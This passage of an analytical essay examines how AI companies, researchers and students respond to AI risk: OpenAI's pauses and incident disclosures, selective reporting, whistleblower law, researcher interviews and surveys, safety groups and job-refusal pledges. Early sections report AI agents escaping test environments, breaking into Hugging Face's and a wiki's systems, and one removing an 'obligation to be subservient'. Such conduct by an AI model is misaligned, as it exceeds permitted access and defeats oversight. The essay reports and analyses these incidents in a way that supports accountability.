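### How much publication contributed

The break-in itself seems to explain most of the technical changes. OpenAI restricted what models could do in its research systems immediately after discovering it, weeks before publishing a full account. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the breach had forced the pause in training. OpenAI's agents had taken over part of its own network, so the company would have had a strong reason to stop and repair the network even if nobody outside had found out.

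OpenAI also said it paused in August because of early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. That evidence came from testing under its published safety policy, so publication may have contributed a little to the pause. But OpenAI might equally have followed the same policy if it had been internal.

OpenAI paused again in September partly because it had been monitoring more closely since August and had found another problem. Before July, it had monitored many of its training runs, but not the tests that led to the break-in. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

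The effect of legal pressure is harder to separate. California sued OpenAI in mid-November over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments, EconoTimes reports. The suit came too late to cause either pause. OpenAI published its new rules only days after the suit, but some of them had already been in force for months. Still, a company's lawyers can expect a suit long before it is filed. SB 53 was also already in force, and in a post of 28 May, OpenAI (2026) had explained how its safety practices fitted the Californian and European requirements.

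Pressure also came from staff. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, linked the company's new willingness to slow down to resignations and public warnings by former researchers, as well as to the security disclosures. By then, more than 1,200 AI company employees had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier".

Publication probably had more influence on what OpenAI disclosed. Because Hugging Face had announced the attack first, OpenAI would have taken a large risk by staying silent after tracing it to its own models. Something similar happened in September, when Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum, which the company had not made public (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). On 16 September, less than two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model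 misalignment* introduced rules for disclosing unintended model behavior, along with six reports from the previous six months. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The order of events suggests that journalists at least hurried the framework, though OpenAI may have been preparing it before the Reuters story.

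Comparing companies would be more informative than studying the history of one. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. A researcher could sort these by severity and check whether companies that published an incident changed their training or testing more than companies that kept a similar one private.

### Companies choose what to report

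The usual objection to these reports is that companies write them about themselves. A company decides which tests to run, which incidents are serious and what to redact, and it can leave out whatever would hurt it most. The wiki incident and the July break-in both show that this concern is reasonable. An internal model caused the break-in, and OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 applied the company's risk assessments to released models, but to internal ones only in some cases.

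Honest reporting can also mislead. Suppose company A's agents do something dangerous 40 times in six months, and company B's agents do so 100 times. A monitors 90% of its agents' work and finds 36 cases, while B monitors 10% and finds 10. Both publish every case they find. A reader who compares the totals will conclude that A had more than three times as many dangerous incidents as B. If customers and journalists punish companies for the number of incidents they disclose, A's managers may decide to monitor less.

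Both companies could fix this problem by also publishing the share of work they monitor. A reader could then divide 36 by 0.9 and 10 by 0.1 to get the true totals of 40 and 100. The calculation assumes that the monitored work is typical and that the monitors miss nothing, so it would be less exact in practice, but it would still be a better basis for a ranking than the raw counts.

A defender of company reports can also reply that even selective ones give outsiders something to check. METR could challenge Anthropic's argument about automated research only because Anthropic had written it down. Outsiders are also gaining more access to the evidence. After the break-in, METR asked companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of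 embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would carry out assessments inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, publication, disputes and conversations with employees.

This is a partial answer, because OpenAI still invites the assessors and negotiates what they examine. An investigator with legal powers, like the American agency that investigates plane crashes, could insist on seeing the safeguards that METR and Redwood had to leave out in August. OpenAI has backed two California bills that would move in this direction, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

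Existing law leaves much up to companies. SB 53 requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but most of the definition concerns death, injury or a catastrophe. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether the July break-in met that test, since nobody was hurt and the agents were mostly trying to improve a score.

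### Employees who want to warn the public

Employees often know what a company has left out of its risk reports. In June 2024, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it mainly covers illegal acts, and many dangerous things an AI company might do were legal. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously.

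The signers asked companies for four promises:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks.
2. To set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let staff discuss risks openly as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

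The first demand concerned a real penalty, because departing OpenAI staff had risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign the clauses Vox exposed, which barred them from criticizing the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had refused to sign the clauses even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the clauses and released most former employees from them in May 2024, before the letter appeared, so the credit belongs to the news coverage and the employees who spoke to journalists. In July 2024, Anthropic said that it had used similar clauses in some severance agreements and would not enforce them.

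OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later that year. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company's disclosure framework of September 2026 came with a new process for staff to report safety problems internally. Employees can propose that the company publish an incident, and if they disagree with the answer, the dispute goes to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The final decision therefore stays inside the company, which is less than the signers of the 2024 letter wanted.

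California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from punishing a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and tell the employee who made a report what they are doing about it.

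This addresses the letter's main complaint about legal risks, but only for staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else may not be covered, and the act does not protect someone who goes to a journalist. In contrast, the EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, can protect people who go public if official channels fail to act or the danger is imminent. But it covers only breaches of the law, so it would not help someone worried about a risk that the law allows.

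It isn't yet clear how many AI researchers have used these protections. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports employees make under SB 53.

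## Interviews that put the risk argument to 97 AI researchers

Writers of risk reports seldom learn why sceptical readers were not convinced. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, which gave sceptics a chance to respond. According to the project's archive, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. About two thirds worked only at universities, and 38 were doctoral students.

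### Two arguments and the objections to them

Gates asked each researcher whether AI would ever be able to replace all current human jobs. At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 said it would, but only about a third of them thought it might happen within 50 years. Gates then presented two arguments about such systems, using an imaginary AI chief executive as the example.

The first is the alignment problem. Suppose someone tells the AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Developers find it hard to turn wishes like these into a mathematical goal, so a highly intelligent system may pursue something its designers did not quite intend, which could be dangerous.

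The second argument concerns instrumental incentives, meaning incentives to seek things that are useful to a system whatever its final goal. The AI chief executive cannot maximise profit if somebody switches it off or blocks its plans. If a human has to approve each plan based on a one-page memo, the system has a reason to leave out awkward facts, even if it has no survival instinct.

For each argument, 55 people said at some point that it was valid. But at least 18 of those who called the alignment argument valid also called it invalid elsewhere in the same conversation. One person did most of the transcript coding and nobody systematically checked it, so these counts are rough.

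Some of those who rejected the alignment argument expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or to choose goals that avoided it. Some thought that alignment did not have to be perfect, or that people would test the systems before using them widely. Others pointed out that humans also have conflicting goals, and thought this suggested a limit on how bad the problem could get. That comparison works only if an AI system has no more power than a person or an organisation. The argument about testing also looks weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

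The most common objections to the second argument were that designers would not create such incentives and that humans or other AI systems would supervise the AI. Seventeen people were more worried about humans misusing AI, and eleven thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

### What the researchers reported afterwards

On 29 July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers. The other 11 had agreed before their interviews that Gates could share their transcripts. The email asked three yes-or-no questions: whether Gates could publish the anonymised transcript, whether the interview had a lasting effect on the researcher's beliefs, and whether it caused them to take any new actions in their work.

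Of the 86, 82 (95%) replied, perhaps partly because Gates needed their permission for the transcripts. Of those who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 (15%) reported taking a new action at work.

Gates published how many people took action but not what they did. One of the 12 might have switched to safety research, and another might have read a paper. Only the switch would clearly change the researcher's own work.

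A "lasting effect" also need not mean that the researcher became more worried. Of the 47 people who had accepted the alignment argument, 21 (45%) reported one, compared with 21 of the other 35 (60%). Some of the sceptics may have found the conversation memorable, or come away with better reasons for their scepticism.

### Why the 12 are hard to interpret

Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors invited responded, which would mean more than 1,800 invitations for 92 interviews. The 12 who reported an action are therefore 15% of those who answered the follow-up but less than 1% of those invited. The invitation offered money and did not mention AI safety, which should have limited the number who took part because they already cared about the subject. But Gates thought the low response favoured friendly, sociable people with time to spare, and such people may also be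 more likely to tell an interviewer that the interview mattered.

Gates emailed interviewees after a paid conversation to ask about Gates's own influence on them, and some would have felt slightly rude saying "no". An independent researcher who asked what they had worked on since February, without mentioning the interview, would probably have got more reliable answers.

The interviews also had no comparison group. Over half a year, some AI researchers take an interest in safety for other reasons, such as a new colleague or a surprising result. If 6 of the 12 would have done the same thing without the interview, its effect would be 7%, not 15%. The sample of 82 is also small, so the 95% confidence interval around the 15% runs from about 9% to 24%.

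### A later programme of calls

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that held one-to-one calls with experienced machine learning researchers and engineers. Staff introduced the risks, as Gates had done, but also discussed jobs, funding sources and research close to the person's own field. They sometimes introduced the person to a safety researcher afterwards. The calls addressed a problem from the 2022 interviews, in which almost everyone interested in alignment research said they would need to learn more, or need a specific research question or some incentive. Courses and reading groups try to meet the same need.

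Arkose held calls with 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025, then closed for lack of funding. About 2.3% of the people it emailed responded. Of the 52% of participants who gave feedback straight after the call, 78% said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone who had a call.

In an earlier set of 115 responses, respondents most often estimated an acceleration of one to three months. Someone who was going to move into safety research anyway and does so two months sooner has changed their conduct only slightly. But Arkose also reached people who were probably not going to make that move. About 62% of its calls came from emails to conference authors, and Arkose judged that 46% of the people on those calls had known nothing about AI safety.

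Arkose also surveyed participants six months after their calls, asking about specific actions they had taken. When it had held 223 calls, 12 people had answered. Five had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research because of it that they said they would not otherwise have done. These answers are more useful than Gates's yes or no because they show what kind of action people took. But most participants had either not answered or not yet reached six months, and people who had acted were probably more likely to reply.

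### A trial that could measure the effect

A randomised trial could separate the effect of the conversation from the other explanations. The organisers would invite conference authors to a paid interview about the future of AI, as Gates did, and randomise only those who accepted. Half would hear the two risk arguments. The other half would spend as long talking to the same interviewers about another subject, such as how to make results reproducible. Everyone would have accepted the same invitation, so the groups should be equally friendly and curious on average.

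Before the first interview, the organisers would publish a list of actions that count, such as starting a safety project, adding a test for dangerous behaviour, delaying a release or changing employer. Two years later, assessors who did not know which conversation each researcher had taken part in would look for these actions in papers, grant records, code releases and career histories. They would check everyone in the original groups, including people who had stopped answering emails.

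Suppose 5% of the comparison group took one of these actions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, the organisers would need about 140 people in each group, or about 1,060 to detect a rise to only 8%. If 5% of invited authors accepted, the smaller trial would take about 5,600 invitations and the larger one over 42,000. Arkose spent about $1,000 per call, including the cost of its other work. At that rate, the smaller trial might cost around $280,000.

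Gates knows who the 97 researchers are, and their papers since 2022 are mostly public. An easier check, which someone could do now, is to see whether the interviewees have published more safety research than similar authors from the same conferences, though this would not remove the selection effect.

### Which written arguments researchers liked

Gates and Collin Burns also tested written and recorded introductions to AI safety. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* describes a pilot study in which about 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR rated each of eight pieces on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

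The participants' favourite was part of "More Is Different for AI", a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last. In their comments, participants often asked for empirical evidence and for authors who worked on AI themselves. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

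The ranking may partly reflect the order in which participants received the pieces, which was the same for everyone. A talk by Gates ranked second, perhaps because participants were being polite about the work of someone running the study. More importantly, participants may have liked a text without being persuaded by it. A reader of the study pointed out that some of the popular pieces made weaker claims about existential risk. Readers might rate a mild article highly because they can agree with it without changing their views much.

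Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured changes in belief directly. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned texts, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, served as the baseline because it did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only 87 people completed the second rating, about 22 per text, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. The reading also took under five minutes, so the results can't show what an hour's conversation would do.

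### What surveys found about researchers' beliefs

Field based the nine statements on objections from 42 of Gates's interviews. About 10% of those invited responded, and of these 111 people, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have agreed with both statements, so agreeing that researchers should be "concerned" evidently commits a person to very little.

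Larger surveys give very different impressions depending on the question. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that the median respondent in 2023 put the chance of human extinction or something similar at 5%, or 10% on one version of the question.

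*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in mid-2024 to an open question about the one thing that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. Another 4% named alignment and control.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters and for asking them to put a probability on extinction. AI Impacts replies that it asked about such outcomes in several ways and got similar answers. The two results are compatible, because someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. The open-ended question measures what researchers are already thinking about, which may matter more for their daily choices. The probability shows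 how seriously they take a danger once somebody raises it.

Two thirds of the respondents in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey thought that "the people who create AI systems" should be accountable for what those systems do. That phrase could refer to the respondent, the respondent's employer or another company, so agreeing with it is a weaker commitment than promising to change one's own work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar view among 272 international experts in late 2025, who assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies. For 18 of 24 risks, these experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% if nothing changed. But a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so their figures are not comparable with the 5% for extinction.

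These surveys don't clearly show whether beliefs changed between 2022 and 2026. Awareness probably grew, since 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment, whereas 67% of Field's respondents knew at least a little about it. However, Field's sample included safety researchers, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts repeats its survey, so it should be the best source for a trend, but as of October 2025 it had not published its 2024 results. O'Donovan and colleagues published their survey in 2026, but it describes opinions from two years earlier, long before the Hugging Face break-in.

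### From belief to conduct

Gates's follow-up data are the closest thing to a test of whether researchers' beliefs predict what they do. The table compares what researchers thought of each argument during the interview with whether they later reported taking a new action at work.

| View during the interview | Researchers who replied | Reported a new action |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the alignment argument | 47 | 9 (19%) |
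| Did not accept it, or gave no view | 35 | 3 (9%) |
| Accepted the incentives argument | 46 | 5 (11%) |
| Did not accept it, or gave no view | 36 | 7 (19%) |

People who accepted the alignment argument reported more action, but those who accepted the incentives argument reported less. Chance could easily explain both differences.

Stated interest was no better at predicting action. Of the 13 interviewees who had said they might be interested in alignment research, 11 answered the follow-up question about action, and none reported any. Seven of 28 people who had said no to such research did report a new action. These numbers are also small, and an "action" could be something other than alignment research, but the results are a reason not to count interested researchers as future safety researchers.

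Believing that powerful AI is coming does not necessarily make people cautious either. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, respondents who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). As a group, they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. O'Donovan and colleagues call for research on how researchers' values affect the systems they build. They found respondents through the respondents' published papers, so a future survey could ask permission to compare each person's answers with what they publish next.

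Researchers' beliefs about their colleagues may also matter. Gates asked 41 interviewees how they would like their colleagues' attitudes to change, and 18 wanted colleagues to care more about ethics or safety. Yet only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. The two samples differ, but AI researchers, like the landlords in the 1972 survey, may underestimate how many others share their views. If so, telling researchers what their colleagues think might change their conduct more than another argument about the risk would. A survey team could test this by sending its results to a random half of the respondents and comparing the two halves' later work.

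## Student AI safety groups and student pledges to refuse employers

The researchers Gates interviewed had already chosen a field, and many would have lost years of work by switching. Students have less to give up, and they could change the profession by entering it with different aims from the people already there or by refusing to work for certain employers. AI safety groups at universities prepare students to enter the profession, while campaigners have organised pledges to refuse jobs at Palantir, Google and Amazon.

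### What a student group does and who pays

*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes the group that Lucy and Josh founded in their last year at the University of British Columbia. Its introductory course had no homework. Six to eight students met for two hours a week, ate a free dinner, read about AI safety in silence for about an hour and then discussed it. A harder course used ARENA, a programming curriculum for people who want to do safety research. Most participants were only halfway through the opening chapter after seven four-hour evenings.

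The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative in Atlanta is larger. In 2025–26 it ran courses in technical research and in policy, eight speaker events and several research projects, and its leaders had about four one-to-one conversations with newcomers each week. They also refer promising members to paid fellowships and jobs. One student came to a dinner, became an organiser within about a week, did a fellowship elsewhere and is now chief of staff at METR.

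Much of the money for such groups comes from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It used to fund student organisers directly, but handed most of that work to Kairos, a non-profit that trains people for careers in AI safety. Kairos gives each group an initial $500 and then a budget for expenses such as meals and rooms, and pairs organisers with experienced mentors. Some graduate students also get a stipend. Kairos received an early grant of $886,285 for this kind of support. Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving over two years for all its programmes. Kairos now supports more than 100 student organisers per semester, up from 15.

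### Where the members went

At least 15 members of the Georgia Tech group moved into paid fellowships or full-time jobs in AI safety during the year. The group accepted about 170 people into its courses from 359 applications, and 15 would be about 9% of those accepted. It also reports 50 to 100 active members, which would make the share 15% to 30%. Neither denominator is quite right, because some of the 15 probably joined in earlier years. The total also counts temporary fellowships the same as permanent jobs.

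The organisers write that almost everyone who has completed a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in the field, showed interest in AI safety early on. They conclude that a group should spend its time on a few very motivated people. But this early interest also suggests that many of these students might have entered the field without a group. Less selective efforts did badly, and only two of the about 40 people who joined the group's self-study cohorts still work with it.

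The UBC group measured intentions as well as careers. Josh had hoped that strong arguments about AI risk would be enough to redirect many students, because they put so little thought into choosing a career. In the first and last sessions of the introductory course, participants anonymously rated their agreement that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 among 22 people to 3.69 among 16, and the median was 3.5 both times.

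Even that small rise may only reflect who dropped out. The 22 first ratings add up to 75 points and the 16 later ones to 59. If all 16 later respondents had also answered the first time, and none had changed their mind, the ratings of the six people who left would total 16 points, an average of 2.7 each. Students with so little intention of working on AI safety seem quite likely to have stopped coming.

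About 50 people took part in the UBC group's programmes in its first year, and Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants who now work on AI safety. They think the group influenced at least some of these choices. Josh suggests that others held back because paid jobs are scarce and competitive, their families expected a more secure career, or they weren't convinced enough. Two people came to a one-day project sprint that the group offered in the week before final exams.

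Holton and Yagudin tried harder to estimate the counterfactual effect of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers to the field into research teams for a few weeks. They followed 101 participants from three online camps and found 21 who first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp project. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left 8 people, or 7.9% of the participants, who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

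In a separate survey, 4 of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal. If it was pivotal for none of the people who didn't respond, the figure would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin estimated 5–10%, with 70% confidence, and put the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

That range is a little too narrow. With 8 cases out of 101, chance alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. A person with no research experience might also have entered the field without the camp, since the camp attracts people already interested in it. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment from a firm whose directors had attended the camp, though Holton and Yagudin disclose this and include estimates unfavourable to the camp.

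### BlueDot's 123 graduates

BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, published enough detail about its 2022 alignment course to show how selection inflates a count. It offered places to 342 of 450 applicants. Two years later, it used online profiles and a survey to follow up with them and found 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety.

| Whom the count includes | People | Share of 342 |
|---|---|---|
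| Everyone working on AI safety two years later | 123 | 36% |
| Without the 18 already doing so when accepted | 105 | 31% |
| Without the 85 who already planned to | 20 | 6% |

The first number is six times the last. BlueDot compared the 20 people's original career plans with what they later did and said, and believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. It credits the course with helping the other 85 find good jobs sooner and do better work in them. That may be valuable, but a person who arrives six months early adds six months of work rather than a whole career.

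The estimate of 20 people could be too low, because people often don't follow through on their plans. If a share *s* of the 85 would have given up their plans without the course, the course's effect would be 20 + 85*s* people. With *s* at 20%, that is 37 people, or 11% of those offered a place. The estimate could also be too high, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after these people had applied, and may have led some of them into AI safety even without the course. BlueDot could get a better estimate by counting how many of the 108 applicants who received no offer, especially those it nearly accepted, work on AI safety now.

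Outside events clearly attract people. Kairos reports that applications to SPAR, its research mentoring programme, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and that many applicants said the Hugging Face break-in or Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had sparked their interest. Kairos has also traced about 80 former participants in its programmes to full-time jobs at AI safety organisations, and credits itself with a large fraction of these moves. But if news stories can more than double applications, some of the 80 might have taken such jobs without Kairos.

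### A close-knit field

Students who join a group also enter a community with its own habits. Navaie summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the AI safety community's online forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. They found that members were closely networked, shared a jargon and relied heavily on trust and reputation. They also saw a risk that members would come to think alike, and noted that a relatively small group had great influence on policy.

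This closeness is partly an advantage for changing what students do. A student who turns down a well-paid job to do safety research may have no classmate who understands why. A group gives her people who expect such choices and approve of them, the two expectations that sustain a norm in Bicchieri's account.

But a group can also narrow what its members worry about. The UBC founders at first welcomed every concern about AI, including bias and deepfakes. Most members then wanted to discuss present-day harms, which brought them into conflict with the founders, who cared more about catastrophes. Lucy and Josh now advise anyone starting a group about catastrophic risks to keep it small until that focus is established. This is sensible advice for running a club, but a student who joins later will meet mostly people who already agree with the founders and may mistake this for agreement among AI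 researchers.

Concentrated funding could add to the pressure. One foundation pays for much of the training, and Kairos is building a shared database of promising people for employers and programmes to search. Participants must consent and can see their own profiles. Still, a student who doubts the field's main assumptions might reasonably wonder whether to say so in front of people who could recommend her. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related criticism that the field's researchers, by building their own intellectual world, left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths.

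### Staff for the frontier labs

Some people who worry about AI object that these groups train staff for the companies building the most dangerous systems. Georgia Tech's placements include Anthropic's fellowship and Meta's alignment team. AI Safety Camp's organisers reported that its alumni had taken one job at DeepMind, one at OpenAI and a contract at Anthropic, though more had gone to independent organisations, including six to Apollo Research.

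In the comments on Kairos's announcement, someone who runs a university group replied that few trainees end up doing capabilities research (work that makes AI more powerful). They argued that accidentally training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would still be worth it, because safety has far fewer people. A commenter answered with an example in which AI progress needs one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers. In this example, high salaries attract plenty of people to capabilities research, so the shortage of safety researchers limits progress. Each new safety researcher then lets a company put nine more people to work on capabilities, even if no trainee ever does such work.

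The fixed ratio is implausible, but the argument depends only on what a company does when it has too few safety staff. If the company waits, as OpenAI did when it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its own standards, more staff would shorten the delay. If it goes ahead anyway, more staff would make the system safer without speeding up the work. Companies have done both, so the number of graduates a group sends to frontier labs doesn't show whether the group slows dangerous work or speeds it up.

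### The pledge against Palantir

Palantir sells data analysis software to companies, armies and government agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that carries out deportations. In September 2019, the Latino campaign group Mijente helped students launch a pledge not to work at Palantir while it worked for ICE. Mijente's *Students Launch Campaign Targeting Palantir* (2019) reported more than 1,200 signers at 17 campuses in ten days. The campaign later counted more than 3,000 students at over 35 campuses.

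The organisers took their model from the Vietnam War, when students tried to keep Dow Chemical, the maker of napalm, from recruiting on campus. According to Mijente's *Students Pledge #NoTechForICE*, Palantir would lose access to talented computer scientists until it changed course. Students also asked universities to stop selling Palantir access to their students. Palantir was paying a Stanford computing forum $24,000 a year and a Berkeley department $20,000.

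*Campus activists find a target at the intersection of immigration and technology* (Kesslen and Ingram, 2019) reported that three conferences dropped Palantir that year, at least one of them before the student pledge began. Carnegie Mellon refused to cut ties, and Duke replied that students should make their own choices. When a Duke student stood beside Palantir's table and told people in the queue about its work for ICE, some of them left. This is one of the few direct observations of people changing their behavior, although leaving a queue is a small step and those who left could still have applied online.

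Palantir kept working for ICE. *Palantir Is Profiting from Trump's Ravenous Appetite for Deportations*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the company renewed its contract in September 2022 for about $90 million over five years. In April 2025, ICE gave it another $30 million to build a system that helps select people for deportation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

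Palantir did not run short of staff either. Its workforce grew by 13% in 2025, even though its chief executive had said he wanted to shrink it to about 3,600 (Fortune, 2026). It might have grown faster, or hired better engineers, without the pledge. Neither Mijente nor Palantir appears to have published figures on how many signers later applied to work there.

The Cornell Daily Sun's *Palantir Hosts 'Invite-Only' Recruitment Event at Cornell, Requires NDA, ID to Attend* (2026) describes a private event in March 2026 for about 30 students, whom Palantir had contacted through engineering clubs. The students had to show identification and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and one of them said the speakers never mentioned the company's ICE contracts. Some attendees would get faster interviews. Eleven days earlier, protesters had ended a talk at Cornell by Anduril, another defence company, after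 about seven minutes. Palantir had begun sending invitations in January, so it can't have been reacting only to that protest.

Secrecy protects a company from hecklers, and it also shields applicants from their classmates' disapproval. Before the event, Cornell activists had tried to attach a social penalty to working at Palantir by putting up flyers for a website with the names and faces of current and former students who worked there. As in the example of Ana and the hiring tool, such a penalty deters people only if others are likely to find out, and a closed event makes that less likely. Publishing students' faces also exposes them to harassment, which could easily turn bystanders against the campaign.

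### The pledge against Google and Amazon

In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud computing to Israel's government and military. *The Pledge*, from the campaign No Tech for Apartheid, commits signers not to take a job or internship at either company until the companies end the contract. About a year after the contract was won, The New Arab's *Hundreds of students boycott graduate jobs at Google, Amazon* reported more than 550 signers. In June 2024 there were over 1,100, from more than 120 universities, according to Wullman's *US students say they won't work at Google, Amazon*. Some signers were young workers rather than students.

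The companies did not give up the contract in response. Google had already fired 28 employees in April 2024 after a sit-in over Nimbus, Fortune (2024) reported. There are no public data on how many signers kept their promise or what happened to applications.

The signers were also spread thinly, averaging about nine per university, compared with roughly 100 for each of the 38 local campaigns against Palantir. A computer science student who knows that 100 people at her university have refused a company may start to think refusing is normal there, whereas nine people on a large campus may never meet. Signature counts varied widely between campuses, though. At one point the pledge against Palantir had 363 signatures at MIT and 362 at the University of Puget Sound, a small liberal arts college, but only 12 at UCLA. A signature from MIT probably worried recruiters more than one from a college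 they seldom visited.

### If someone else takes the job

The usual objection to such pledges is that someone else will take the job. Palantir has no obvious shortage of applicants. Burleigh (2025) reported that over 500 people applied for its four-month fellowship for school leavers, which ended with a class of 22. If there were 22 places and 500 applicants, about 480 would have had to withdraw before a place went empty, although the quality of the class would have dropped sooner.

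The cost of a refusal to the employer can be written as:

Loss = *T* − *r* × *q* × (*T* − *d*)

Here *T* is the number of months the refuser would have worked there, *r* is the chance that the employer fills the job, *q* is the replacement's output as a share of the refuser's, and *d* is the number of months the job stays empty. The figures in the table are invented.

| | New graduate | Rare specialist |
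|---|---|---|
| Months they would have stayed (*T*) | 24 | 24 |
| Chance of filling the job (*r*) | 100% | 60% |
| Replacement's relative output (*q*) | 95% | 70% |
| Months the job stays empty (*d*) | 1 | 8 |
| Loss to the employer | 2.2 months | 17.3 months |

For the graduate, the calculation is 24 − 0.95 × 23, so the company loses about two months of work when the graduate gives up two years there. It loses eight times as much work when the specialist refuses.

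Most people who sign a pledge would never have joined the company anyway. If 1% of the 3,788 signatures on the pledge not to work for Palantir came from people who would have, and they all kept their word, the pledge would keep 38 people from joining. Palantir would lose about 7 years of work in total if they were all easily replaced, or about 55 if they were all rare specialists. Its staff do more than 7,200 years of work in two years. The company could absorb either loss, so a pledge of this size has to work mainly by some means other than depriving it of labor.

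A refusal may give the company information. IEEE Spectrum's *Engineers Say "No Thanks" to Silicon Valley Recruiters, Citing Ethical Concerns* describes Anna Geiduschek, a software engineer who told an Amazon recruiter in 2018 that she would not consider working there while Amazon hosted Palantir's software. The recruiter replied, "Wow I honestly had no idea," and promised to tell the leadership. Amazon had approached her, so it knew it was losing someone it wanted, whereas a student who signs a petition and never applies doesn't appear in a recruiter's figures.

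Such messages may be rare, however. One recruiter of technology executives and engineers told Kesslen and Ingram that fewer than 10% of candidates asked about an employer's position on social issues or its willingness to accommodate employees' views. Another thought that protests could prompt employees already considering leaving to quit. If so, a campus campaign might harm a company more through the loss of experienced staff than by deterring graduates from joining.

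Refusal can also backfire if the people who refuse are the ones who would have objected from inside. In 2019, about 200 Palantir employees signed a letter saying that the company's work for ICE troubled them. If a graduate refuses to join, the job goes to someone who may not mind the contract, and the formula leaves out the arguments she would have made at work. But a new employee has little influence over which contracts a company accepts, and she would be helping to fulfil them while she argued. Experienced employees can put more pressure on a company by protesting or resigning over a contract, because they know how its systems work and are harder to replace.

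## Employee protests over military AI at Google, 2018 to 2026

Google's employees have twice tried to stop the company from selling AI to the American military. In 2018, they got it to give up a contract. In 2026, they objected to a much broader one, and Google signed it anyway.

### Project Maven

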